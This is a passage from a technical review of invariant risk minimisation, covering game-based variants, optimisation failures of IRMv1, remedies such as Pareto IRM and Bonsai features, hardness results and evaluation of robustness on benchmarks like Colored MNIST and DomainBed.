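These weights are almost exactly what Example 1 gives with $\sigma^2=0.04$ and $\sigma^2=4$. ERM's weights are then 0.33 and 0.67, and the regression in the quieter environment has weights of 0.96 and 0.04. That environment has so little noise in $Y$ that ordinary regression there is already nearly causal. The capped game usefully selects this regression automatically, but it can do so only because one of the environments has a nearly causal regression. In Example 1 with variances of 10 and 20, neither environment does.

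The uncapped game reached the ERM solution because training used small gradient steps of equal size, which have the same effect here as in the ensemble game on Example 1.

A penalty on large weights does not have the effect of a cap, and for a squared penalty the reason takes one line. Suppose each environment adds $\mu\lVert w_e\rVert^2$ to its risk. Setting both gradients to zero and adding them gives

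$$\Sigma_1(s-w_1^*)+\Sigma_2(s-w_2^*)+\mu s=0, \qquad s=w_1+w_2,$$

which is the condition for ridge regression on the pooled data. The penalty creates an equilibrium, but for small $\mu$ it is practically ERM. The neural networks in the 2020 image experiments also had a penalty on large weights. Their equilibria need not resemble those of linear models, but the calculation is another reason to doubt that longer training would have improved those results.

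Ahuja and colleagues also ran a larger test with five causes and five effects of the label. A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 5.

| Noise that varies | Hidden common cause | ERM, 20 samples | Capped game, 20 samples | ERM, 1,000 | IRMv1, 1,000 | Invariant causal prediction, 1,000 | Capped game, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the label | No | 4.82 | 6.14 | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
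| In the label | Yes | 4.57 | 8.03 | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| In the effects | No | 2.82 | 7.96 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| In the effects | Yes | 3.59 | 9.31 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

With 1,000 samples, the capped game beat ERM and IRMv1 in all four settings. It led by the most when the label noise varied, which again means that one environment had almost no label noise. With 20 samples, it was worse than ERM in every setting and worse than always answering zero. Training always lasted 200 passes through the data, so the smallest datasets allowed far fewer updates, and the players may not have had time to reach the cap. IRMv1 may also have been at a disadvantage. Its penalty weight was originally tuned on a separate validation environment, but Ahuja and colleagues had only two environments, so they had to tune it on data like the training data.

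### Cycling in min-max training

Cycling can also occur in a game that has an equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new point is $(x-\eta y,\; y+\eta x)$, and its squared distance from the equilibrium is $1+\eta^2$ times the old one. The players circle the equilibrium and move slowly away from it.

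The extragradient method corrects this by having each player take a trial step, compute the gradient at the trial point, and use that gradient to step from the original point. For $xy$, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for small steps. With $\eta=0.1$, a thousand ordinary steps multiply the distance by about 145, while a thousand extragradient steps reduce it to 0.7% of its starting value.

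*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) added such a step to the Adam optimiser to train generative adversarial networks on photographs. The extra step stabilised training, but without it, performance eventually dropped noticeably.

Another approach is to smooth the players' responses, so that they shift towards better moves instead of jumping to the best one. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) analyses this for games with finitely many moves. Less smoothing brings the resting point closer to the true equilibrium, but makes the dynamics less stable and increases cycling. If an equilibrium fails a condition the paper calls uniform stability, some forms of smoothing never settle there. When smoothing works, combining it with averaging shrinks the error as $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

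Researchers have tried better solvers on two problems close to IRM. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) uses the extragradient method to minimise the highest risk in any training environment. The risks are quadratic in the model's parameters and the opponent's objective is linear in the environment weights, so the problem meets the method's standard assumptions. But this is the objective of robust optimisation, and in Example 1 even a model that minimises it exactly puts most of its weight on $X_2$.

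The other problem is domain-adversarial training. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, show that plain gradient descent can violate the conditions for convergence in this setting. They replace it with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate several gradients per step to follow the path of training more closely. This improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the iterations. The goal is still to match feature distributions, which is the wrong goal for Example 1.

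The min-max form of IRM, in which an opponent trains a rival classifier for each environment, may never settle if the features are learned too. With fixed features the game cannot cycle, because the gradient for the shared classifier does not depend on the rivals, and their gradients do not depend on it. But when the features can change, the model can multiply them by ten and divide its own classifier by ten, which leaves its predictions unchanged but makes the rivals' predictions ten times too large. Until the rivals adjust, this lowers the model's objective under squared loss without making the model any more invariant. If the scale of the features is unlimited, no state with useful features is a Nash equilibrium.

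Some recent methods therefore aim for the weaker semi-Nash equilibrium. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) proves that one exists for its own min-max objective when the environments are known. The proof uses only continuity and bounded parameter sets, so it gives no procedure for finding the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues' convergence proof does not show that training reaches a semi-Nash equilibrium either.

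### Damping the ensemble game

Remedies for cycling help players reach an equilibrium when one exists. The uncapped ensemble game often has none, and the same remedies can then stop the oscillation at the wrong point. The next table applies several of these remedies to the feature with optima of 0.9 and 0.6, assuming equal variances and equal amounts of data. If the feature is spurious, the correct total weight is 0.

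| Procedure | Sum of the two weights |
|---|---|
| Full best responses, in turn | Alternates between 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Full best responses, at the same time | Alternates between 1.5 and 0 |
| Average over turns | 0.75 |
| Small gradient steps | 0.75 |
| Small extragradient steps | 0.75 |
| Two-speed updates, with player 1's steps ten times larger | 0.87 |
| Weights capped at 2, in turn | 0.6 |

Averaging, small steps and the extragradient method all give the ERM solution. Two-speed updates favour whichever environment is updated faster. Only the cap gives a smaller weight than ERM does, because it changes the game so that an equilibrium exists.

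Gupta and colleagues encountered the oscillations in federated learning, where they make it hard to decide when the clients should stop exchanging classifiers. The researchers tried only to make good stopping points easier to find, not to eliminate the oscillations. With a memory of five past classifiers per client, F-IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST swung about once every 50 rounds instead of at every step.

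The memory also changes where the sum settles. With small gradient steps, the sum in the one-feature example settles at 0.5, below both optima. That is closer to zero than ERM's 0.75, but the memory shrinks invariant features by the same proportion. It also makes the separate weights move apart faster.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues is relevant to whether the oscillation is a fault. They let each client take more gradient steps on its own data before communicating, which brought each update closer to a full best response. When each client used all its data for every update, training accuracy converged, but test accuracy was lower than with the usual small updates. This fits the analysis of the image experiments, where the ensemble ignored colour only temporarily and each environment's own best classifier relied on it.

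## Why the penalty is hard to minimise

IRMv1 minimises a single loss, so it does not cycle as the games do. But gradient descent only follows the slope from its starting point, and with this loss that often leads to a model that predicts nothing, or back to one that relies on the spurious feature.

### The starting point

For a linear model with squared loss, the predictors with zero penalty in one environment form an ellipsoid. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the ellipsoids of several environments intersect in separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. To move from one piece to another, training must pass through predictors with a positive penalty, and a large $\lambda$ makes this harder by increasing the penalty's weight in the objective.

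In Example 1 the pieces are two points, the empty predictor and the causal rule $X_1$. The two weights add up to 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, so every path between them includes a predictor whose weights add up to ½. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the lowest loss of any such predictor is about 193, against 60 for the empty predictor and 30 for the causal rule. Gradient descent with small steps therefore stays near the empty predictor if it starts there. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the lowest loss is about 53, and a downhill path leads from the empty predictor past the predictors whose weights add up to ½. A downhill path also leads from the ERM weights to near the causal rule, even with $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

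Neural networks usually start with small random weights, so their first outputs are close to zero. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) trained randomly initialised networks on Colored MNIST using nine methods, including IRMv1, with five penalty strengths each. All nine failed, and IRMv1 reached only 54.0% test accuracy, barely better than guessing. In the two-bit version of the task, they found that the penalties of IRMv1 and two other methods are low near the empty predictor, which explains the failure.

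A collapsed model gives nearly the same output for every input. Its penalty is close to zero, and its loss equals that of a constant guess, which is a cross-entropy of 0.69 when two classes are equally common. Huh and Baidya's failed IRMv1 runs had this loss. The usual remedy is to train with ERM first. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample program, which fits a linear model, instead starts every weight at 1, far from the zero weights of a collapsed model.

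### Timing and size of the penalty

Pretraining with ERM amounts to keeping the penalty weight small or zero at first and making it large later, as in Ahuja and colleagues' rerun of IRMv1. The right time to raise it is hard to find. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou varied pretraining from 0 to 250 epochs and found that too much could lower final accuracy by more than 20 points.

The best schedule for IRMv1 reached 68.9% test accuracy, compared with 72.1% for a network trained without colour. The IRMv1 figure is optimistic, because the penalty weight, pretraining length and stopping point were chosen by test accuracy. In the two-bit task, the route from the ERM solution to the invariant one often runs along a narrow ravine or uphill, so the effect of pretraining length seems essentially unpredictable.

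A large penalty late in training may still be too weak. In another experiment, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou started from a network that had learned only shape and trained it on the coloured images with the largest penalty weight in their search range. Test accuracy fell with all six methods they report, as the network came to rely more on colour. They suggest that the constraints may have spurious solutions, or that the penalties may be too weak to enforce them.

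Example 1 illustrates the second reason. At any finite $\lambda$ some weight remains on $X_2$, so training that starts at the causal rule moves away from it. The weight is roughly $(19/\lambda)^{1/3}$, so increasing $\lambda$ a thousandfold reduces it only tenfold. A penalty strong enough to make this weight negligible by the end of training would trap the model near zero if applied from the start.

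### Conflicting gradients

Moving from the ERM solution of Example 1 to the causal rule lowers the penalty but raises the total risk from 1.9 to 30, so the two objectives conflict. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, found such conflicts for several invariance methods across a range of penalty weights. They treat risk and penalty as separate objectives and look for a Pareto optimal model, meaning that no other model is at least as good on both and better on one.

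Minimising a weighted sum can miss some of these models. Suppose model A has risk 1 and penalty 9, model B has 6 and 5, and model C has 9 and 1. All three are Pareto optimal, but no value of $\lambda$ selects B, even if B generalises best. A has a lower sum than B when $\lambda$ is below 1.25, and C has a lower sum than B when $\lambda$ is above 0.75.

The invariant predictor is sometimes not even Pareto optimal. In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, a predictor that uses colour has zero penalty and a lower risk than the invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRMv1 objective. Chen and colleagues therefore add the variance of the risks across environments, the penalty used in the simpler version of REx. This term penalises the colour-based predictor, whose error differs between the two environments, but not the invariant predictor, whose error is the same in both. They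 prove that, for two-bit problems of this kind, the two penalties together allow exactly the predictors that the original IRM constraint allows.

Their method, Pareto IRM, first trains with ERM. It then recomputes the weights of the three objectives at every step to move the objectives' values towards preset proportions. In most experiments they gave the risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance relative priorities of 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST and on a variant in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time instead of 75%.

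| Method | Colored MNIST | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| REx, variance version | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| ERM without colour | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Pareto IRM was less than a point better than REx on both datasets, so most of the gain on the variant came from penalising the variance. The adaptive weights did help by two to three points when both penalties were present.

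Chen and colleagues also tested Pareto IRM on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world tasks such as detecting tumours and identifying wildlife. Among nine methods, IRMv1 had an average rank of 7.67, ERM 4.50, the two penalties with fixed weights 4.00 and Pareto IRM 2.17. Even with fixed weights, the two penalties therefore achieved two thirds of Pareto IRM's improvement in rank over IRMv1. Pareto IRM beat ERM on four of the six datasets but did worse on the other two, including wildlife photographs, where its F1 score was 27.9, compared with 30.8 for ERM and 15.1 for IRMv1.

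Like REx, the added penalty counts against the causal rule when the label noise varies between environments, as it does in Example 1.

### Features the network has not learned

The IRMv1 penalty can discourage a network from using colour, but it does not teach the network to recognise shape. If the network has not yet learned a useful shape feature, the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to make uninformative predictions. ERM pretraining does not reliably teach this feature, because colour already explains most of the training labels.

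Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou therefore build a varied set of features before they apply any penalty. Their procedure, which they call Bonsai, works as follows on Colored MNIST:

1. Train a first model with ERM.
2. Divide the training images into those the first model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Train a second model to minimise the higher of the two groups' average losses. A model that relied on the same feature as the first would do badly on the second group, so it has to find another.
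3. Train a single network whose features let two separate linear layers reproduce the answers of the two models.

IRMv1 or another method then starts from this network. Freezing the network's features, so that training changes only the final layer, prevents the observed drift from the perfect start. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST, again with settings chosen on the test data.

| Starting point | IRMv1 | REx, variance version | ERM |
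|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 27.3 ± 0.4 |
| ERM pretraining | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 27.3 ± 0.4 |
| Bonsai features | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 43.4 ± 2.8 |
| Bonsai features, frozen | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 69.9 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

IRMv1 scored only one point higher with frozen Bonsai features than when it started from the best ERM features, but freezing them removed the need to guess how long to pretrain. Without freezing, starting from Bonsai features was worse than starting from ERM features.

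Bonsai's features also worked when shape was a better predictor than colour. IRMv1 then scored 80.3% with frozen features and ERM 71.7%. A competing method that looks for the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% on the original dataset to 51.0%, because the easiest feature was now the right one. Bonsai keeps both features and uses the invariance penalty to choose between them.

On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, the features mattered more than the penalty. Models were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth, with settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals. Replacing ERM pretraining with frozen Bonsai features raised IRMv1's accuracy from 68.6% to 78.0% and plain ERM's from 66.6% to 78.2%. The spread between runs fell from 6.8 points to 2.1 for IRMv1 and from 9.8 to 2.6 for ERM.

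Adding features can reduce accuracy, as when a third round of discovery lowered IRMv1's accuracy on Camelyon17 to 72.7%. The model from that round scored only 61.8% by itself, and the final network had to fit that model's weaker features into a representation of the same size.

### Networks that memorise the training data

A large network can make the penalty vanish by fitting the training labels almost perfectly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves this with a short argument. Let $g$ be the derivative of an environment's risk as all predictions are scaled up or down, and suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of scale. Changing the scale by $g/L$ in the right direction then lowers the risk by at least $g^2/2L$. Since the risk cannot fall below zero,

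$$g^2 \le 2L\,R^e.$$

Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, the outputs have a mean square of 1, and the loss is squared error, so that $L=2$. A network with a training error of 0.001 then has a penalty of at most 0.004 per environment, whatever features it uses. On Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are random flips, a network can reach an error this low only by memorising individual images. The memorised answers don't help on new images, where the network may rely on colour instead.

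A sign of this failure is a penalty near zero together with training accuracy above the limit set by the label noise. On Colored MNIST, that limit is 75% for a model that uses only shape. In the last 50 passes of one experiment in the 2025 paper, IRMv1's penalty approached zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of two modified versions with higher penalties.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues varied the width of a small network on Colored MNIST. Almost every IRM method lost accuracy when the hidden layers had more than the usual 390 units. From about 800 units upwards, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and their own BLOC-IRM were the most resilient.

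Bayesian IRM uses a probability distribution over the model's parameters instead of a single best estimate, and encourages that distribution to be the same in every environment. Sparse IRM removes connections from the network, which leaves the network less capacity to memorise. With small batches and the standard width, Bayesian IRM scored 68.7% and sparse IRM 68.8%, compared with 68.3% for IRMv1. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the 2025 paper reports 66.5% for Bayesian IRM and 64.7% for IRMv1. On VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four sources, IRMv1 scored higher, with 58.4% compared with 56.7% for Bayesian IRM.

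The 2025 method instead strengthens the penalty by simulating environments that differ more than the real ones. Let $J_e$ be the average squared gradient of the individual examples in environment $e$. Because $J_e$ is an ordinary average, a weighted sum of these values is the penalty for a mixture of environments. As in REx, some weights may be negative. If the weights add up to 1 and none is below $\alpha_{\min}$, the highest penalty over $n$ environments is

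$$(1-n\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e.$$

A second version uses the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance. This avoids the abrupt changes in gradient that occur when the environment with the largest $J_e$ changes.

The paper first tests the method on a regression problem with five causes, five effects and constant label noise. The two training environments differ in the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. The causal error is the average squared error of the weights on the causes.

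| Spread in the two environments | IRMv1 | Variance version | Maximum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

All the true weights are 1, so a model that ignored the causes would have an error of 1. When the environments were most similar, none of the three methods did better than that. Extrapolation helped most in the middle case, where the differences between environments were small but large enough to exaggerate usefully.

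On Colored MNIST the better version depended on the size of the network.

| Method | Small network, 0.3 million parameters | ResNet-18, 11.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 65.7 ± 1.6 | 64.7 ± 0.5 |
| Variance version | 65.9 ± 1.6 | 68.1 ± 0.4 |
| Maximum version | 67.0 ± 1.0 | 66.8 ± 0.6 |

IRMv1 lost one point when the network became about 40 times larger. That is less than the variation between runs of the small network, so the comparison is weak evidence that network size is the main problem. On PACS, the variance version scored 75.9%, IRMv1 75.5% and ERM 76.7%.

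Extrapolation also magnifies the label noise in $J_e$. With $\alpha_{\min}=-1$, the penalty in Example 1 is 2,800 for the causal rule and zero for the empty predictor.

### Batch size and agreement between classifiers

Most early experiments on Colored MNIST computed each update from all 50,000 training images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues argue that these updates have too little randomness for training to escape poor local minima. Mini-batches of about 1,000 images raised the average accuracy of seven IRM methods from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less. The best was sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reached 67.6%.

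Smaller batches also narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from 2.5 points with the full batch to 1.1 points with mini-batches. Part of the apparent advantage of one IRM method over another was therefore due to batch size. However, small batches make it more important to estimate the penalty from two independent samples.

Disagreement between classifiers fitted to the same features in different environments may also indicate a problem. Averaging these classifiers does not by itself make the model invariant. In Example 1, the average of the two regressions on both features has weights of 0.07 and 0.93, almost the same as ERM. When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tried averaging alone, the resulting classifier was seldom optimal in the individual environments. BLOC-IRM therefore adds a gradient penalty. At each iteration, it takes one gradient step for each environment's classifier,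 averages the results, and differentiates through those steps to update the features.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared BLOC-IRM with ERM and IRMv1 on five image datasets using ResNet-18. Coloured objects and CIFAR-MNIST have artificial spurious features. In CelebA, the task is to detect smiles, and the spurious feature is hair colour. The table gives average accuracy over the test environments.

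| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

The improvement over ERM was at most one point on the last three datasets. In the 2025 extrapolation paper, which also used ResNet-18 but a different choice of test environment, BLOC-IRM did worse than ERM: 71.3% against 76.7% on PACS, and 51.2% against 57.7% on VLCS.

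### Could any algorithm do better?

A better optimiser might avoid some of these failures, but finding invariant predictors is hard even without neural networks or sampling error. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with two environments and exactly known covariances. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of input variables gives the same least-squares coefficients in both environments, with at least one coefficient nonzero. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists suspect, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the number of variables.

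The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". The task is to find values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. Gu and colleagues show how to quickly convert any such formula into the covariances of two environments, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one invariant set. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

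The problem remains hard even when cases with several conflicting answers are excluded. In one such case from Gu and colleagues, $X_2$ equals $Y/2$ plus noise in the first environment and $2Y$ plus noise in the second. If $Y$ and the noise both have variance 1, regression on $X_2$ gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both, so $X_2$ looks as invariant as the true cause. They exclude such cases by requiring the coefficients to differ between environments whenever an added variable would improve the pooled prediction. The problem is still NP-hard under this restriction, although the proof then uses a randomised conversion. It also remains hard when every non-invariant set differs clearly between environments, and when each variable is correlated with only a few others.

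Example 1 has only three non-empty sets of variables, which are easy to check. With 20 variables there are about a million sets, and with 50 about $10^{15}$. The theorem applies to the hardest cases as the number of variables grows, so many practical problems may still be easy. It also applies to selecting subsets of given variables, so it does not prove that training IRMv1 on a neural network is hard. It does rule out a method that is fast and reliable on every linear problem of this kind. According to Gu and colleagues, fast algorithms cannot achieve even a reasonable prediction error in the worst case, unlike in ordinary sparse regression.

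They propose an easier problem that gives up exact invariance in general:

$$\min_\beta\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}_e\left[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\right] + \gamma\sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

Before fitting the model, the method calculates a weight $w_k(j)$ for each variable. This weight is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when they include that variable. The setting $k$ controls how much computation goes into the weights. Once the weights are known, the problem is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

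With $\gamma=0$ the solution is ordinary pooled regression, and increasing $\gamma$ moves it continuously towards the invariant rule. If the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, a small $k$ is enough to reach that rule exactly. Otherwise $k$ may have to be as large as the number of variables, which takes as much computation as an exhaustive search.

The absolute value in this penalty avoids a weakness of IRMv1. In Example 1, if the penalty fell only on $X_2$, the method would recover the exact causal rule as soon as $\gamma$ times the weight on $X_2$ reached 30, whereas IRMv1 only approaches that rule as $\lambda$ grows.

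Intermediate values of $\gamma$ can also be useful. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one training environment and 70% in the other. A strictly invariant model ignores the background, which is sensible if future cows may all stand on sand. If most of them will still stand on grass, a model that gives the background some weight may predict better.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
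|---|---|---|
| Outputs are nearly constant, and the loss equals that of a constant guess | Training started too close to the empty predictor | Train with ERM first, then raise the penalty weight |
| Results change sharply with the length of pretraining | Risk and penalty pull in opposite directions | Pareto IRM, or frozen Bonsai features |
| Test accuracy falls during penalised training | The penalty is too weak to keep the spurious feature out | Freeze the features, or raise the weight late in training |
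| The penalty is near zero and training accuracy exceeds the limit set by label noise | The network has memorised training labels | A smaller or sparser network, Bayesian IRM, or an extrapolated penalty |
| A small model has no penalty but still uses the spurious feature | The scalar penalty misses the violation | Add the variance of the risks, if label noise is constant |
| Full-batch training stalls at a poor solution | The updates have too little randomness | Mini-batches of about 1,000, with two independent samples for the penalty |
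| Classifiers from different environments disagree | The features still contain unstable information | BLOC-IRM, with ERM as a check |

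## Testing whether the trained model is robust

Most remedies for failed training add a setting that researchers must choose, such as a penalty weight or a stopping point. They usually try several values and keep the model that does best on held-out data from the training environments. This favours models that rely on spurious features, because an invariant model is by design somewhat less accurate on such data.

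### Choosing the settings

In Example 1, the best penalty weight depends on which data the researcher holds out. On fresh data from the two training environments, ERM has an average error of 0.94 and the causal rule has 15, so a researcher comparing penalty weights will choose the smallest. In the environment with a reversed effect, ERM's error is 74 and the causal rule's is 10, so the researcher will choose a very large weight. But that second choice uses labelled test data, which the method is meant to do without, and anyone who had such data before deployment could train on it.

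Holding out a whole training environment for validation helps only if the spurious relation breaks down in that environment, and someone has to know enough about the problem to find one where it does. Suppose Example 1 had a third environment with $\sigma^2=30$, and it was held out. Because $X_2$ still follows $Y$ closely there, the ERM rule would have an error of about 1.0 and the causal rule an error of 30, so validation would favour the ERM rule.

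*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets that supports all three ways of choosing settings: on training environments, on a held-out environment and on the test environment. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and selection rules, so their results were hard to compare. The final version of the study covered fourteen algorithms, none of which beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one point under the same conditions.

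*Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this result arises because the algorithms differ mainly in how strongly they limit the model's complexity, directly or as a side effect. If so, the rule for choosing settings would matter at least as much as the algorithm.

DomainBed's protocol does not prevent every leak of information from the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) points out that test data can still influence the range of settings researchers search. It recommends testing each trained model on several environments and starting from networks pretrained without labels.

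Later comparisons on natural image shifts gave results much like DomainBed's. Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing IRM variants on PACS in 2023. Only Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across environments, beat ERM, with 70.2% against 70.0%.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) distinguishes four problems that can cause a low test score: underfitting the training set, test classes that the features cannot separate, features that are misaligned between training and test data, and a classifier that is not invariant. Refitting only the last layer helps to tell them apart. If even a layer fitted to labelled test data does badly, the problem is in the features. If one layer could work for both training and test data but training produced a different one, the problem is in the classifier. This diagnosis uses test labels, so it cannot be used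 to choose the settings for a fair comparison.

### One test environment can mislead

Zhang and colleagues ranked the ensemble game first, Fishr second and IRMv1 third in the single standard test environment for Colored MNIST, where colour is misleading in 90% of cases. The order reversed when they tested the same models in environments where colour was misleading in less than 40% of cases.

A short calculation explains the reversal. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour matches the label, $B$ its accuracy on the rest, and $\beta$ the share of misleading colours. The overall accuracy is

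$$(1-\beta)A+\beta B,$$

which is a straight line in $\beta$. An invariant model has a flat line. Across the 19 test environments, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.95, the game's average of 65.7% and gap of 8.8 points put $A$ and $B$ at about 61% and 71%. Because the game did best when colour was usually misleading, the higher figure belongs to the images with misleading colours. The model had learned to use colour backwards, and the standard test rewarded it for this.

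Two well-separated values of $\beta$ are enough to draw the line only when a single known feature changes. In that case, the other 17 environments mainly reduce noise. Natural environments differ in many ways at once, so two of them may not include the change that matters.

### Calibration across environments

Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, the answer is right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

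$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* measures invariance by the variance of calibration error across environments. The IRM condition requires the average label for each model output to be the same in every environment. A model meets this condition if it is calibrated in every environment, or if it is overconfident by the same ten percentage points in all of them.

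Equal calibration errors do not guarantee invariance. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour and is always 85% confident is right 80% and 90% of the time, so it is overconfident by five points in one and underconfident by five in the other. Its ECE is 5 points in both, and the variance across them is zero. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that models are overconfident everywhere. It is safer to record the direction of the error and to include an environment where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. There the same classifier is right 10% of the time and its ECE is 75 points. A model that always answers 50% would also pass the test if the classes are balanced, so calibration has to be read together with accuracy.

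The paper compared six methods on Colored MNIST and on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, which have natural or mild shifts. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 was about equally well calibrated in the training and test environments, and a larger penalty weight improved its calibration in the test environment. ERM and the game were overconfident in the test environment. The table gives averages over the other three datasets.

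| Method | Test accuracy | Variance of ECE across environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 31.1 |
| IRM with the information bottleneck | 76.8% | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0% | 20.2 |
| Ensemble game | 76.7% | 9.2 |
| Pareto IRM | 75.5% | 17.0 |

IRMv1's calibration varied more than ERM's on these datasets, mostly because of VLCS, where its variance was 66 and ERM's was 18. The game had the lowest variance on this measure by a small margin, and the information bottleneck had the lowest on two other calibration measures. The researchers stopped training early at thresholds chosen to make the methods' test accuracies similar, so these accuracies don't show which method is more accurate.

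### Shortcuts that researchers put into text

IRM has done best in experiments where researchers deliberately vary a known shortcut. The most systematic recent example is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, from November 2026, which introduced shortcuts into three text-classification datasets in three ways. In the first, the label determines an extra word in the text. In the second, a hidden common cause affects both the label and the word. In the third, the researchers keep mostly texts in which an existing feature agrees with the label. The shortcut is stronger in one training environment than in the other, and its correlation with the label is reversed in the test data.

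All the models use DistilBERT with frozen weights and a linear layer on top, trained with either ERM or IRMv1. In all nine combinations, IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM but lower accuracy on familiar data. The last column of the table gives the share of future cases that would have to come from the reversed environment for IRM to be the better choice.

| Dataset | Origin of the shortcut | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed | IRM's loss on familiar data | Break-even share |
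|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Label | 11.7% | 67.2% | 5.6 points | 9% |
| Amazon reviews | Common cause | 50.1% | 63.8% | 3.6 points | 21% |
| Amazon reviews | Selection | 54.4% | 72.1% | 5.5 points | 24% |
| AG News | Label | 41.7% | 79.8% | 4.1 points | 10% |
| AG News | Common cause | 24.4% | 69.9% | 11.7 points | 20% |
| AG News | Selection | 75.6% | 83.6% | 4.5 points | 36% |
| Film genres | Label | 14.7% | 72.8% | 2.2 points | 4% |
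| Film genres | Common cause | 62.2% | 69.1% | 2.2 points | 24% |
| Film genres | Selection | 20.9% | 70.1% | 7.8 points | 14% |

ERM is often the better choice for someone who expects the shortcut to reverse only rarely. IRM did no better than ERM when the environments were identical, as the theory predicts, but even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between environments often helped IRM.

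Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, models had to tell two professions apart from short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was largest when the professions were similar, because ERM then relied more on gender. For attorneys and paralegals, though, IRM reached only 47.1%, no better than guessing.

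The second test inserted actors' names into film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. DistilBERT already associates these names with other things, so they are harder to separate from the real content. A penalty weight of 10 raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 lowered it to 70.4%, but narrowed the accuracy gap between reviews with helpful names and those with misleading names from 30 points to 6. Overall accuracy does not show this gap, and which model is better depends on how often misleading names will occur.

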